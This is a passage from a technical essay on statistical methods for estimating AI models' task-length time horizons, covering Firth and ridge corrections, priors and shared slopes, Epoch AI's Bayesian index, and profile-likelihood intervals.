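- FLAC (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate) keeps the added results but labels them as artificial. It then refits everything by maximum likelihood, with a separate intercept for the labelled results. It predicts 5.16 and 16.83 percent.

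Both restore the correct average. In the two-length example, they also make the horizon much longer:

| Fit | Slope | Predicted success at 16 hours | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 75% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Firth | 0.89 | 70% | 10.5 hours | 31 hours |
| Ridge, C = 1 | 0.93 | 81% | 16.6 hours | 47 hours |
| FLIC | 0.89 | 82% | 17.3 hours | 51 hours |
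| FLAC | 0.80 | 83% | 19.4 hours | 65 hours |

Firth and FLIC have the same slope, so the 20-hour difference between their horizons comes entirely from the intercept. Flattening the curve lengthens the horizon, as it does with a ridge penalty, but the ordinary Firth correction also lowers predicted success at both lengths, which offsets part of the increase. Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*, warn of a similar effect in medicine, where errors in the Firth model's predictions can carry over into treatment effects calculated from the fitted curve.

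### An unbiased slope does not give an unbiased horizon

The horizon satisfies log₂ h = α/β, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Focused median bias reduction*, give the leading error that remains when a smooth function is applied to unbiased coefficients. For a log horizon, it works out as

average error in log₂ h ≈ (log₂ h − x̃) / (β² × I)

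If a strong AI model's horizon is far beyond the pivot length, the estimate is too long on average, because making the slope too shallow by some amount lengthens the horizon more than making it too steep by the same amount shortens it.

Maximum likelihood has this error too, but its slope also tends to be too steep, and the two errors partly cancel. Removing the bias from the coefficients can therefore make the average horizon less accurate. The next table applies the leading terms to 200 independent runs on the hypothetical suite, with a true slope of 0.6. Averages are on the log scale.

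| Fit | Average error, 16-hour horizon | Average error, 60-hour horizon | Share of estimates too long, 60-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | +3% | +9% | 46% |
| Firth | +4% | +19% | 51% |
| FLIC | +7% | +28% | 55% |

The Firth correction does best in the last column. An estimated horizon is too long exactly when the fitted curve is above 50% at the true horizon. With the Firth correction, the fitted log-odds at the true horizon average about zero, so the curve is too high there about as often as it is too low. FLIC raises the intercept and loses this property, so it is a poor choice for estimating horizons even though its predictions are better.

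Someone who fits a trend line to log horizons needs estimates that are right on average and might prefer maximum likelihood, while someone who reports a single horizon might prefer an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. This choice matters little compared with the random error. For the 60-hour horizon, the standard deviation is about one doubling, so estimates of 30 or 120 hours would be unsurprising.

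Other methods aim directly for estimates that are too high half the time. *Median bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (2016) changes the score much as Firth did, but centres it on its median instead of its mean. Converting a log horizon to hours preserves order, so if the log estimate is too high half the time, the estimate in hours is too. Benussi and colleagues extend the idea to any smooth function of the coefficients, without refitting the model. In one test, they simulated 10,000 data sets based on 2,500 bank customers and estimated how a customer's balance affects the chance of default. The correction almost eliminated the median bias but increased the mean bias and slightly increased the typical error. It would do little for a 60-hour horizon estimated from 200 independent runs, because the Firth estimate is too long 51 percent of the time, which is already close to half.

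Warm's weighted likelihood, an older method from test theory, estimates a person's ability from questions whose difficulty is already known. The psychometrics project dexter (2020) describes it as deliberately biasing the estimated success rate to make the ability estimate less biased. If the slope is also known, the Firth penalty reduces to ½ ln T and gives Warm's estimate. The log horizon is then proportional to the one remaining coefficient, so the problem with ratios disappears. With the slope fixed at 0.6 in the two-length example, this correction shortens the horizon from 154 hours to 99.

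### How it performs in simulations

In *Estimating logit models with small samples*, Rainey and McCaskey (2021) simulated data sets with 30 to 210 observations and three to nine predictors, generating 50,000 for each combination of settings. They then estimated a coefficient whose true value was 0.5. In the worst case, with 30 observations and nine predictors, maximum likelihood estimates were 122 percent too high on average, while Firth estimates were 12 percent too high. If anything, the comparison favoured maximum likelihood, because they dropped separated data sets from its results but kept them for Firth.

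The reduction in random error was more important than the reduction in bias. With 30 observations, three predictors and the rarest outcome tested, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimates was about double that of the Firth estimates. With 210 observations it was still 6 percent higher. A horizon fit has just one predictor, so the gains would usually be smaller.

Puhr and colleagues compared more methods, in 45 scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. The data sets had 500 to 3,000 observations and ten predictors, and the outcome occurred in 1 to 10 percent of cases. The following results are for 500 observations, an outcome rate of 5 percent and the largest effects, with coefficients in standardized units.

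| Method | Average bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.029 | 0.288 |
| Firth | 0.009 | 0.259 |
| FLAC | 0.016 | 0.252 |
| Log-F prior | 0.012 | 0.266 |
| Cauchy prior | 0.024 | 0.251 |
| Tuned ridge | 0.124 | 0.244 |

The log-F and Cauchy priors are weak priors centred on zero. In most of the scenarios Puhr and colleagues tested, tuned ridge had the smallest typical error but by far the largest bias. The Firth correction had the lowest bias in 28 of the 36 scenarios with real effects. For a horizon beyond the longest task, ridge's bias is the greater concern, because it consistently lengthens the estimate. Puhr and colleagues excluded the few separated data sets, so their results provide little evidence about data like the two-length example.

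These studies measured errors in coefficients and predictions. Zhang, Pradhan and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation*, tested something closer to a horizon: the dose of a drug that produces half its maximum effect. Their curve levels off at high doses, so it is not an ordinary logistic fit, and the Firth correction and the Jeffreys penalty give different answers. They simulated 1,000 trials at each sample size. With 50 patients, the results were as follows:

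| Method | No estimate | Unstable estimate | Mean squared error of the log dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.3% | 15.2% | 6.2 |
| Firth | 0% | 3.3% | 7.2 |
| Jeffreys penalty | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1 |

The error for maximum likelihood leaves out the trials in which it failed, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. But the Firth correction also had larger errors with 100 patients, when maximum likelihood failed in only 3.8 percent of trials. In another test, with 200 patients and higher half-effect doses, Firth gave more biased estimates of the half-effect dose than maximum likelihood did, even though it reduced the bias in the size of the maximum effect. This is good evidence that correcting coefficients need not improve estimates of a quantity like a horizon. All the true doses were within the range tested, so the study doesn't show how well any of the methods extrapolate.

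The Jeffreys penalty's success does not guarantee good horizon estimates, because the result depends on which quantities the fit treats as coefficients. Writing the curve with log₂ h and β instead of α and β adds a term of ln β to the penalty. This term favours steeper curves and lowers the horizon in the two-length example from 31 hours to 24. Changing the unit of task length does not affect the result.

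### When runs are not independent

The correction adds one success and one failure in total, so its influence depends on how much data the analyst claims to have. Counting repeated runs on a task as independent therefore makes the correction too weak. Suppose again that the 44 runs in the two-length example came from five 1-hour tasks and one 16-hour task. An analyst could enter one success rate per task instead of every run:

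| How the analyst counts the results | Slope | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many runs, same success rates | 1.40 | 13.7 hours | 27 hours |
| 44 independent runs | 0.89 | 10.5 hours | 31 hours |
| Six tasks | 0.47 | 4.4 hours | 34 hours |
| Weights summing to 1 | 0.24 | 22 minutes | 20 hours |

Counting tasks instead of runs nearly halves the slope and cuts the 80% horizon by more than half. The 50% horizon hardly changes, partly because the flattening and the pull toward one half happen to move it in opposite directions in this example.

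The bottom row matters because METR's code appears to have scaled its weights to sum to about 1. With those weights, the added success and failure outweigh the entire data set. The fitted curve gives an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, even though the AI model completed all forty of its 1-hour runs. Anyone who adds the Firth correction to such code would first need to rescale the weights to sum to roughly the number of tasks or task families.

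## Priors on the slope, and one slope for all AI models

The Firth correction uses only the runs being fitted, but evaluators have usually already fitted curves to other AI models and found similar slopes. A prior lets them use this knowledge. It gives each possible slope a probability before the runs are taken into account, and the fit then balances the prior against the likelihood. For a strong AI model, both the centre and the strength of the prior can change the horizon a great deal.

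### What a ridge penalty assumes

A ridge penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the slope with mean 0 and variance C. A slope of zero would mean that task length has no effect on success. Because the prior is symmetrical, it also gives a 50 percent chance to negative slopes, which would mean that AI models do better on longer tasks. METR's results rule out both zero and negative slopes.

METR's old penalty had the effect of a C between 0.07 and 0.10, which corresponds to a prior on the slope with a standard deviation of about 0.3 per doubling. METR's fitted slopes are typically around 0.6, so the prior gave ordinary slopes a fairly low probability.

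The value toward which the penalty pulled the slope mattered more than the strength of the pull. For Claude Opus 4.6, the penalty pulled the slope from 0.41 toward zero and lengthened the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 14.5. An equally strong pull toward 0.58, roughly the average slope across AI models, would have raised the slope to about 0.43 and shortened the horizon to about 11 hours.

### Priors that pull less hard

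Statisticians have proposed weaker priors that still keep the slope finite. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues recommended a Cauchy distribution in 2008, and Greenland and Mansournia recommended a family called log-F in 2015. Both are centred on zero, like ridge, but they treat steep slopes differently:

- A normal prior pulls with a force proportional to the slope, β/C, so it pulls hardest on the steepest curves.
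- A Cauchy prior with scale s pulls with a force of 2β/(s² + β²). This force fades once β is larger than s, so strong evidence for a steep slope can win easily.
- A log-F prior pulls with a force of m(σ(β) − ½), which never exceeds m/2. The analyst chooses m.

The log-F prior is convenient because an analyst can apply it by adding one record to the data. The record has m/2 successes and m/2 failures, with the predictor set to 1 and the intercept left out. With m = 1, the prior gives a 95 percent probability that one more unit of the predictor multiplies the odds by something between 1/648 and 648. With m = 2, the range is 1/39 to 39. A doubling of task length multiplies an AI model's odds of success by about 0.55, so both priors allow for much larger effects than anyone expects.

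*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026) recommends translating priors into data in this way, because people can then examine the added data as critically as the real data. The paper, a response to US regulators' support for Bayesian clinical trials, also asks analysts to publish a second analysis without any informative prior and to use priors that are realistic given the background data. A prior centred on zero is unrealistic for horizons by that standard, though a weak one does limited harm.

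The Cauchy prior also depends on the rescaling that Greenland objected to, because Gelman and colleagues set its scale at 2.5 for the rescaled predictor. In the two-length example, this is equivalent to a scale of 1.09 per doubling and gives a 50% horizon of 46 hours. If the analyst instead rescaled by the spread of task lengths in the hypothetical suite, the scale would be 0.40 per doubling and the same 44 runs would give a horizon of about 380 hours.

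### Learning the prior from other AI models

A hierarchical prior is centred on the average slope of all the AI models tested. It treats each AI model's slope as a draw from a common distribution,

β for one AI model ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

and estimates the mean μ and the spread τ from all the AI models at once. If β̂ is the best slope for one AI model's own runs and I is the information those runs contain about it, the combined estimate is approximately

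(I × β̂ + μ/τ²) / (I + 1/τ²)

Under a hierarchical prior, an AI model with many informative runs mostly keeps its own slope, while one with few is pulled toward the average. If the prior's spread, τ, is large, the AI models are in effect fitted separately. As τ shrinks to zero, every AI model gets the same slope, so a shared slope is the limiting case of the prior.

METR's published fits give rough values for μ and τ. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay about METR's fitted curves, listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ratios run from 3.5 to 6.8, which corresponds to slopes from 0.77 down to 0.50. The slopes average about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The essay's author thought the list had some rounding errors, but these would hardly change the average.

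With τ = 0.07 and 200 independent runs on the hypothetical suite, an AI model with a 1-hour horizon would get 43 percent of its slope estimate from its own runs and the rest from the group. A model with a 60-hour horizon would get only 14 percent from its own runs.

Even τ = 0.07 may be too large. With 200 independent runs, the standard error of the slope is about 0.08 for the AI model with a 1-hour horizon, so estimation error alone could produce a spread of 0.07. But the AI models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are partly correlated, and the spread understates those errors. The listed slopes are consistent with identical true slopes but don't prove that the true slopes are identical.

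These are the most probable curves for the two-length example under several priors, all with a free intercept:

| Prior on the slope per doubling | Fitted slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Log-F, m = 1 | 1.28 | 30 hours |
| Log-F, m = 2 | 1.12 | 35 hours |
| Cauchy, centre 0, scale 1.09 | 0.93 | 46 hours |
| Normal, centre 0, standard deviation 1 (ridge, C = 1) | 0.93 | 47 hours |
| Normal, centre 0.6, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.87 | 53 hours |
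| Normal, centre 0.6, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.67 | 105 hours |
| Normal, centre 0.6, standard deviation 0.07 | 0.61 | 145 hours |
| Slope fixed at 0.6 | 0.60 | 154 hours |

The more realistic priors give the longest horizons here, because the slope that best fits the 44 runs alone is infinite, and only a strong prior lowers it to 0.6. The same kind of prior shortens the horizon for Opus 4.6, whose own slope is shallower than average.

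A full Bayesian analysis produces a distribution of horizons instead of the most probable curve. Analysts should then quote the median, because the mean is infinite under any of these priors that allows slopes close to zero, where the curves are very shallow and have extremely long horizons.

In a simulation reported in *HBMIRT*, a software paper from educational testing, hierarchical priors had advantages over both weakly informative priors and maximum likelihood in fairly small samples. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues present a general hierarchical framework for AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that evaluation data are often nested and that testing the most advanced AI systems is expensive, both good reasons to pool information.

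### A shared slope predicts held-out results better

METR arrived at the shared slope while correcting its own mistake. It had been pulling slopes toward zero, decided that this made little sense, and tried pulling them toward their average instead. Predictions on held-out tasks kept improving as the pull grew stronger, so METR took the pull to its limit and gave every AI model the same slope.

To test each fit, METR removed one AI model's runs on one task family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. It repeated this for every pair of AI model and task family, and scored the predictions by both squared error and log-likelihood. The shared slope scored best on both measures. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each AI model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

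The test had a small flaw that favoured the shared slope. METR removed only one AI model's runs on the family, so other AI models' results on the same tasks still helped determine the common slope. Separate fits didn't use those results. A single family can't have much effect on one slope estimated from about 20 AI models, but it would be better to remove the family's runs for all of them.

Nguyen and Fithian did that with 26 AI models. They split METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores:

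- The log score and the Brier score (squared error) measure predictions at every task length.
- The other two measure the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The score for the 50% horizon charges 0.5 for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.5 for each success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the charges are 0.8 and 0.2.

They calculated each score with three weightings: equal weight for each task, equal weight for each task family, and METR's square-root compromise. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 results. The exception was the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. That result is the closest of the 12 to what METR's headline number is meant to estimate, although the shared slope did better on the same score under the other two weightings.

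As with cross-validation of C, none of these scores can test a horizon beyond the 30-hour end of the suite. Estimates of 40 hours and 400 hours would get the same score for the 50% horizon, and their log and Brier scores would differ only as far as the two curves' predictions differ on shorter tasks. The scores are therefore good evidence that a shared slope helps predict results on METR's tasks, but only indirect evidence that it helps extrapolate beyond them.

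### Sharing the shape as well as the slope

Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with log task length. Their first alternative replaces log₂ t with a smooth function f that can bend but never falls:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own α, but all of them share β and f. METR had also tried splines, but they did no better than the shared-slope fit. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR gave each AI model a separate spline, which meant estimating each shape from far fewer results.

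Their second alternative is an item-response fit, which estimates a difficulty for each task from the results of all the AI models. The difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus two random terms, one for the task's family and one for the task itself. The family term replaces METR's square-root weights.

Both alternatives beat the shared-slope logistic fit on all 12 results. The gains came mostly from AI models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the alternatives comes from the combined results.

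Within the flat region from 2 to 30 minutes, a task that takes people ten times as long is only slightly harder for an AI model. Improving a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some AI models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals.

Both alternatives nearly match the shared-slope logistic fit for the strongest AI models, so most of the improvement is of little use for estimating a frontier horizon. Moving from separate slopes to a shared one matters far more for that purpose. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly straight line above 30 minutes may not continue beyond the longest tasks in the suite. There could be another flat stretch or a steep one there, and no fit to the present tasks would reveal it.

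The item-response fit also gives each AI model an ability score, α. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published log horizons with an R² of 0.996, visibly better than the horizons from the same fit do. METR's numbers may therefore rank AI models and measure the gaps between them well, even where they are less accurate as estimates of hours.

### What happens if the shared slope is wrong

An error in the shared slope directly changes a frontier model's estimated horizon. In the two-length example, a slope of 1.0 gives a horizon of 41 hours and a slope of 0.6 gives 154 hours. The runs are only 1.7 times as probable under the steeper slope, so an analyst who fixes the wrong value can't detect the error from them.

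The same happens with more data. Suppose an AI model on the hypothetical suite has a true horizon of 60 hours and a true slope of 0.5. A shared slope of 0.6 would give it a horizon of about 40 hours, by the pivot rule. If the true slope were 0.7, the estimate would be about 85 hours. For an AI model with a true horizon of 1 hour, either mistake would change the estimate by only a few percent, because its horizon is close to the pivot length.

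AI models of middling capability have the most informative runs, so they largely determine the shared slope, but the estimates for the strongest models depend on it most. Sharing a slope is reasonable only if strong models' success falls with task length about as fast as weaker models' does.

Sharing a slope also can't remove a bias that affects every AI model. Errors in task length flatten all the curves, so they flatten the average too. When METR adjusted its shared-slope fit for Opus 4.6 with SIMEX, the 50% and 80% horizons both fell by 6 percent. The two horizons can change by the same percentage only if the slope stays the same, so the adjustment did little or nothing to correct it. If the shared slope is 12 percent too shallow, as the earlier rough calculation for the hypothetical suite suggests, the correct shared-slope horizon for Opus 4.6 would be a little over 7 hours rather than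 8 hours 20 minutes.

### Do newer AI models have different slopes?

A shared slope would make frontier horizons too long if newer AI models had steeper curves than older ones, and too short if they had shallower curves. Under a logistic curve, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope, so a change in the slope would make the two horizons grow at different rates. METR describes the two trends as very similar, which suggests a stable slope. However, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw the two horizons grow together at first and then diverge.

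The published slopes do not support the idea that curves are getting steeper. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that they are getting shallower, though it describes the trend as noisy, with an R² of about 0.3. Its slopes are 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to the 0.38 for METR's human testers. The trend was statistically significant among OpenAI's models alone (p of about 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test), but across all companies it became significant only when Opus 4.5 was added.

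Much of the OpenAI trend seems to come from one early model. In the commenter's list, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct has by far the steepest curve, at 0.77. The five GPT-4 models after it average 0.59, as do the six models from o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The essay says there is a case for leaving GPT-3.5 out, because METR had to test a substitute for the original model.

The shallow slope of Opus 4.5 is harder to dismiss, since the corrected slope of Opus 4.6 is similar, at 0.41. But at least three distortions flatten the curves of strong AI models in particular:

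| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|
| With METR's old penalty | 0.37 |
| Corrected | 0.41 |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task length | 0.53 |
| Corrected, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 0.65 |
| One slope for all AI models | 0.58 |

The essay's slopes appear to predate METR's correction, so the penalty would have flattened them too. Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. If METR's family weights count as independent runs, Opus 4.6's slope of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.1 and is less than two standard errors below the shared slope. These figures suggest that the true slope has changed little, and that a shared slope is a better guess for a frontier AI model's slope than an estimate from its own runs.

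The essay also shows that a measure that depends on a small difference in slopes can be very unreliable. It defines a human-relative horizon as the task length at which an AI model's curve crosses the human one, which is calculated by dividing by the difference between the two slopes. This horizon is 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years, for Opus 4.5, whose slope nearly equals the human one. The author warns against taking the Opus 4.5 figure literally and shows that it would fall to 36 minutes if the human testers were more reliable.

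### The dispute over 80% horizons

The slope matters most in practice for the 80% horizon, which someone deciding whether to rely on an AI model would want to know. Moss claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for randomly picked tasks. This claim is part of a larger analysis that also compared competing growth curves for AI capability.

Moss fitted a Bayesian version of the two-parameter logistic, a standard tool of educational testing:

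log-odds of success = a(ability − difficulty)

Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, a. A task with high discrimination sharply separates strong AI models from weak ones. METR's usual fit gives each AI model its own slope, whereas Moss gives each task its own, so AI models share slopes here too. Difficulty rises with log task length, plus a random term, because some tasks are unusually hard or easy for their length.

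That random term was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random ones, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

Kwa, from METR, agreed with Barry that METR's ordinary fit is closer to the random-task horizon. Kwa added that METR can't calculate the horizon for a task of typical difficulty, because it never estimates a typical difficulty. Moss accepted that it was wrong to equate METR's figures with typical tasks, but doubted that they matched either definition, since METR doesn't explicitly average over difficulty.

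An ordinary logistic fit does that averaging implicitly. If difficulty varies around its average with a standard deviation of s doublings, and the curve for typical tasks has slope β, then average success follows another curve that is very nearly logistic, with slope

β / √(1 + πβ²s²/8)

A fit to the results of all tasks estimates this shallower slope directly. Only a fit that separates out difficulty, as Moss's does, needs an extra step to add difficulty back in.

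Two other results support METR's position. LOESS, which doesn't assume a logistic curve, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes before any adjustment for errors in task length, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes from the logistic fit. Each local line in METR's LOESS fit used half the data, so this check is coarse, but it would have revealed a tenfold error. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response fit explicitly averages over the difficulty of a new task, and for the strongest AI models it nearly matches the shared-slope logistic fit.

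Variation in difficulty can't fully explain Moss's gap either. If an AI model always completed tasks below a certain difficulty and always failed the rest, its 80% horizon for random tasks would be 0.84 standard deviations below the one for typical tasks, a factor of 4.7^0.84, or 3.7. Randomness in its results would make the gap smaller, but Moss's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26. The rest of the gap may come from tasks with low discrimination, on which even a strong AI model often fails. Barry noted in the same discussion that a fit with a separate discrimination for each task has to account for the variation in discrimination when calculating horizons.

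Barry had also built a Bayesian fit, and its random-task 80% horizons for the best AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected that his fit differed from Moss's mainly in its treatment of tasks that no human had timed. Moss treated all tasks alike, while Barry handled timed and untimed tasks separately and defined the horizon only for the timed ones. Barry's 50% horizons were often longer than METR's too, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the increase.

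For the last AI model on Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Moss's fit gave 5 minutes for random tasks and 110 minutes for typical ones. Moss had not tested how sensitive the results were to the priors and later described 80% horizons in general as "very prior-driven". METR's figure is the safest of the three because it lies well within the range of task lengths in the suite and can be checked against simple averages of results on tasks of similar length.

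### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adopted a Bayesian fit for its main measure of capability in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where the slope and difficulty belong to the benchmark. All AI models therefore share the same slope on a given benchmark, but different benchmarks can have different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per index point, so an AI model needs to gain about 13 points for its expected score to rise from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

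The earlier version also fitted logistic curves to the scores, as Epoch AI explained on the index's previous page. The main change is in how Epoch describes uncertainty. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly. Epoch now reports the average of each AI model's distribution with a 90 percent interval.

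The priors are mostly weak:

| Quantity | Prior before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Capability of each AI model | Any value from −50 to 50 equally likely |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | The same, with difficulties summing to zero |
| Slope of each benchmark | Lognormal with median 1 and a spread learned from the data |
| Spread of the slopes | Lognormal with median 0.5 |
| Noise in each benchmark's scores | Lognormal, with the median and spread learned from the data |

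A lognormal prior allows only positive slopes, so it rules out AI models doing better on harder benchmarks. With a spread of 0.5, it puts 95 percent of slopes between 0.38 and 2.7 times the typical slope. It suits slopes much better than a ridge penalty because it is centred on a typical value and the data determine how strongly it pulls estimates toward that value.

The flat prior on capability does not restrain the estimate for a very strong AI model. That estimate depends on benchmarks the AI model has not yet mastered, and Epoch includes an AI model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule excludes AI models whose scores are nearly all perfect or nearly all zero, since those scores would provide little information about capability.

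Perfect scores still cause problems for the AI models that qualify. Epoch describes the scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so it records 100 percent as 99.9 percent. Tim H objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 2026) that this choice affects the index.

The formula shows why it could. Take a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, the middle of Epoch's prior, and ask how strongly one perfect score favours an expected score of 99 percent over one of 90 percent:

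| Perfect score recorded as | Evidence for 99% over 90% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 180,000 to 1 |

The AI model's answers are the same in every row. The strongest AI models have the most perfect scores, so this setting affects them most, much as METR's penalty did. Epoch could test the setting's effect by refitting the index with several clipping limits. It could also avoid the problem by modelling the number of correct answers, since a count of 50 out of 50 needs no clipping.

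## Profile likelihood and other ways to state the uncertainty

The two-length example (40 successes in 40 runs at 1 hour, 3 in 4 at 16 hours) has given horizons from 16 to 154 hours, depending on the fit. A profile likelihood interval shows how little evidence the runs provide for one of those horizons over another. It keeps the maximum likelihood estimate and adds the range of other horizons that fit the results nearly as well.

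### Testing one horizon at a time

The procedure needs nothing beyond METR's own formula, in which the horizon h is one of the two numbers to estimate:

1. Fix the 50% horizon at some value, such as 100 hours.
2. Find the slope that makes the results most probable given that horizon.
3. Subtract the resulting log-likelihood from the highest one any curve can reach, and double the difference.
4. Keep the horizon if the answer is at most 3.84, then try the next one.

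In large data sets, twice the drop in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time when the tested horizon is the true one, so the horizons for which it stays at or below 3.84 form a 95 percent interval. *A double‐Cox model for non‐proportional hazards survival analysis with frailty* describes this as inverting a likelihood ratio test. The interval excludes a horizon if the results are more than 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting curve overall as under the best-fitting curve with that horizon.

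Refitting the slope at step 2 matters most. A horizon of 1,000 hours looks implausible with a slope of 2, but the test is whether any slope makes it plausible. The method also works for quantities calculated from several coefficients. *Bootstrap Model-Based Constrained Optimization Tests of Indirect Effects* applies it to a product of three coefficients, holding the product fixed while refitting the rest of the model.

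### The two-length example has an interval of 850 years

| Horizon tested | Best slope | Twice the drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.33 | 6.82 |
| 10.9 hours | 1.43 | 3.84 |
| 12 hours | 1.50 | 3.04 |
| exactly 16 hours | infinite | 1.05 |
| just over 16 hours | nearly infinite | 0.00 |
| 24 hours | 1.97 | 0.01 |
| 47 hours | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| 154 hours | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.45 | 2.30 |
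| 100,000 hours | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| 7.5 million hours | 0.18 | 3.84 |
| none (flat curve) | 0 | 5.05 |

The interval runs from 10.9 hours to about 7.5 million hours, which is 850 years. (The jump at 16 hours arises because a curve that crosses 50% exactly there must predict 50 percent success on the 16-hour tasks, while one that crosses slightly later can match the observed 75 percent.)

The interval is lopsided because the data are stronger evidence against short horizons than against long ones. A horizon well below 16 hours conflicts with the three successes at that length, whatever the slope. A very long horizon is possible if the curve is shallow, and the evidence against shallow curves is weak. As the horizon grows without limit, the curve becomes flat, with the same 98 percent success at both lengths. The interval has an upper end only because the data reject that flat curve, with a likelihood-ratio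 statistic of 5.05 against a cutoff of 3.84. If one of the forty 1-hour runs had failed, the statistic would be 2.42, below the cutoff, and the interval would have no upper end.

An infinite upper end means that the tasks cannot rule out any longer horizon, not that the method has failed. Systems biologists routinely publish such intervals. In *Viral RNA Degradation and Diffusion Act as a Bottleneck*, a model of influenza infection, six of the 17 parameters in a table of profile intervals have no upper limit. The best estimate of one rate is 10,000 per minute, with an interval from zero to infinity. Someone who saw only the estimate would think the experiment had measured that rate. *Confidence intervals by constrained optimization* treats profile intervals as a standard way to check whether data can constrain a parameter in practice.

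The same test can be run on the other fits, with any penalty included in the quantity that drops:

| Fit | Horizon | 95% profile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 16 hours | 10.9 hours to 7.5 million hours |
| Firth | 31 hours | 9.4 hours to about 420 million hours |
| Ridge, C = 1 | 47 hours | 11.3 hours upward, with no limit |
| Slope fixed at 0.6 | 154 hours | 24 to 4,400 hours |

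Heinze and Schemper recommended penalized profile intervals of this kind for Firth fits. Here the Firth interval is even wider than the unpenalized one, although the Firth estimate of 31 hours looks more sensible than the maximum likelihood estimate. With the ridge penalty, the interval has no upper limit, because the penalty is zero for a flat curve, which makes that curve harder to reject. Only fixing the slope gives a usable interval, and it does so by treating the main source of uncertainty as known. A Bayesian interval with a tight prior on the slope makes a weaker version of the same assumption. Any apparent precision in the figures of 31, 47 and 154 hours comes mostly from the assumptions behind them.

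The 3.84 cutoff is approximate with four runs at the longer length, and adding a penalty makes it more approximate. It doesn't matter whether the upper end is 7 million hours or 70 million.

### Wald intervals fail where they are needed most

Most software reports a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It's quick to compute because the fit already produces the standard errors. *Optimal Experimental Design Based on Two-Dimensional Likelihood Profiles* lists the interval's weaknesses: it approximates the log-likelihood by a parabola, it depends on how the analyst writes the parameter, and it can include impossible values.

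Wald tests have a further problem near separation, the Hauck–Donner effect. As an estimated coefficient grows, its standard error eventually grows faster, so the Wald statistic can fall even as the evidence gets stronger. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) revisits Hauck and Donner's 1977 example of two groups of 100 observations, with 25 events in the first. The Wald statistic for the difference between the groups rises with the number of events in the second group up to 91 events, then falls. With 99 events it is 5.5, about the same as with 65. The likelihood ratio statistic, which profile intervals use, rises from 33 with 65 events to 142 with 99.

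Yee proves that in a two-by-two table the effect requires a log odds ratio of at least 2. With a typical slope of 0.6, two task lengths differ by that much when one is ten times the other, and nearly every horizon fit covers at least that range. A wide range alone does not produce the effect, but it can when failures are also sparse.

Fieller's method is a better shortcut, designed for ratios such as the log horizon, α/β. Instead of putting a standard error on the ratio, it asks at which task lengths the fitted log-odds are within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In the notation of the earlier sections, it keeps a log length x if

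(α − βx)² ≤ 3.84 × [1/T + (x − x̃)²/I]

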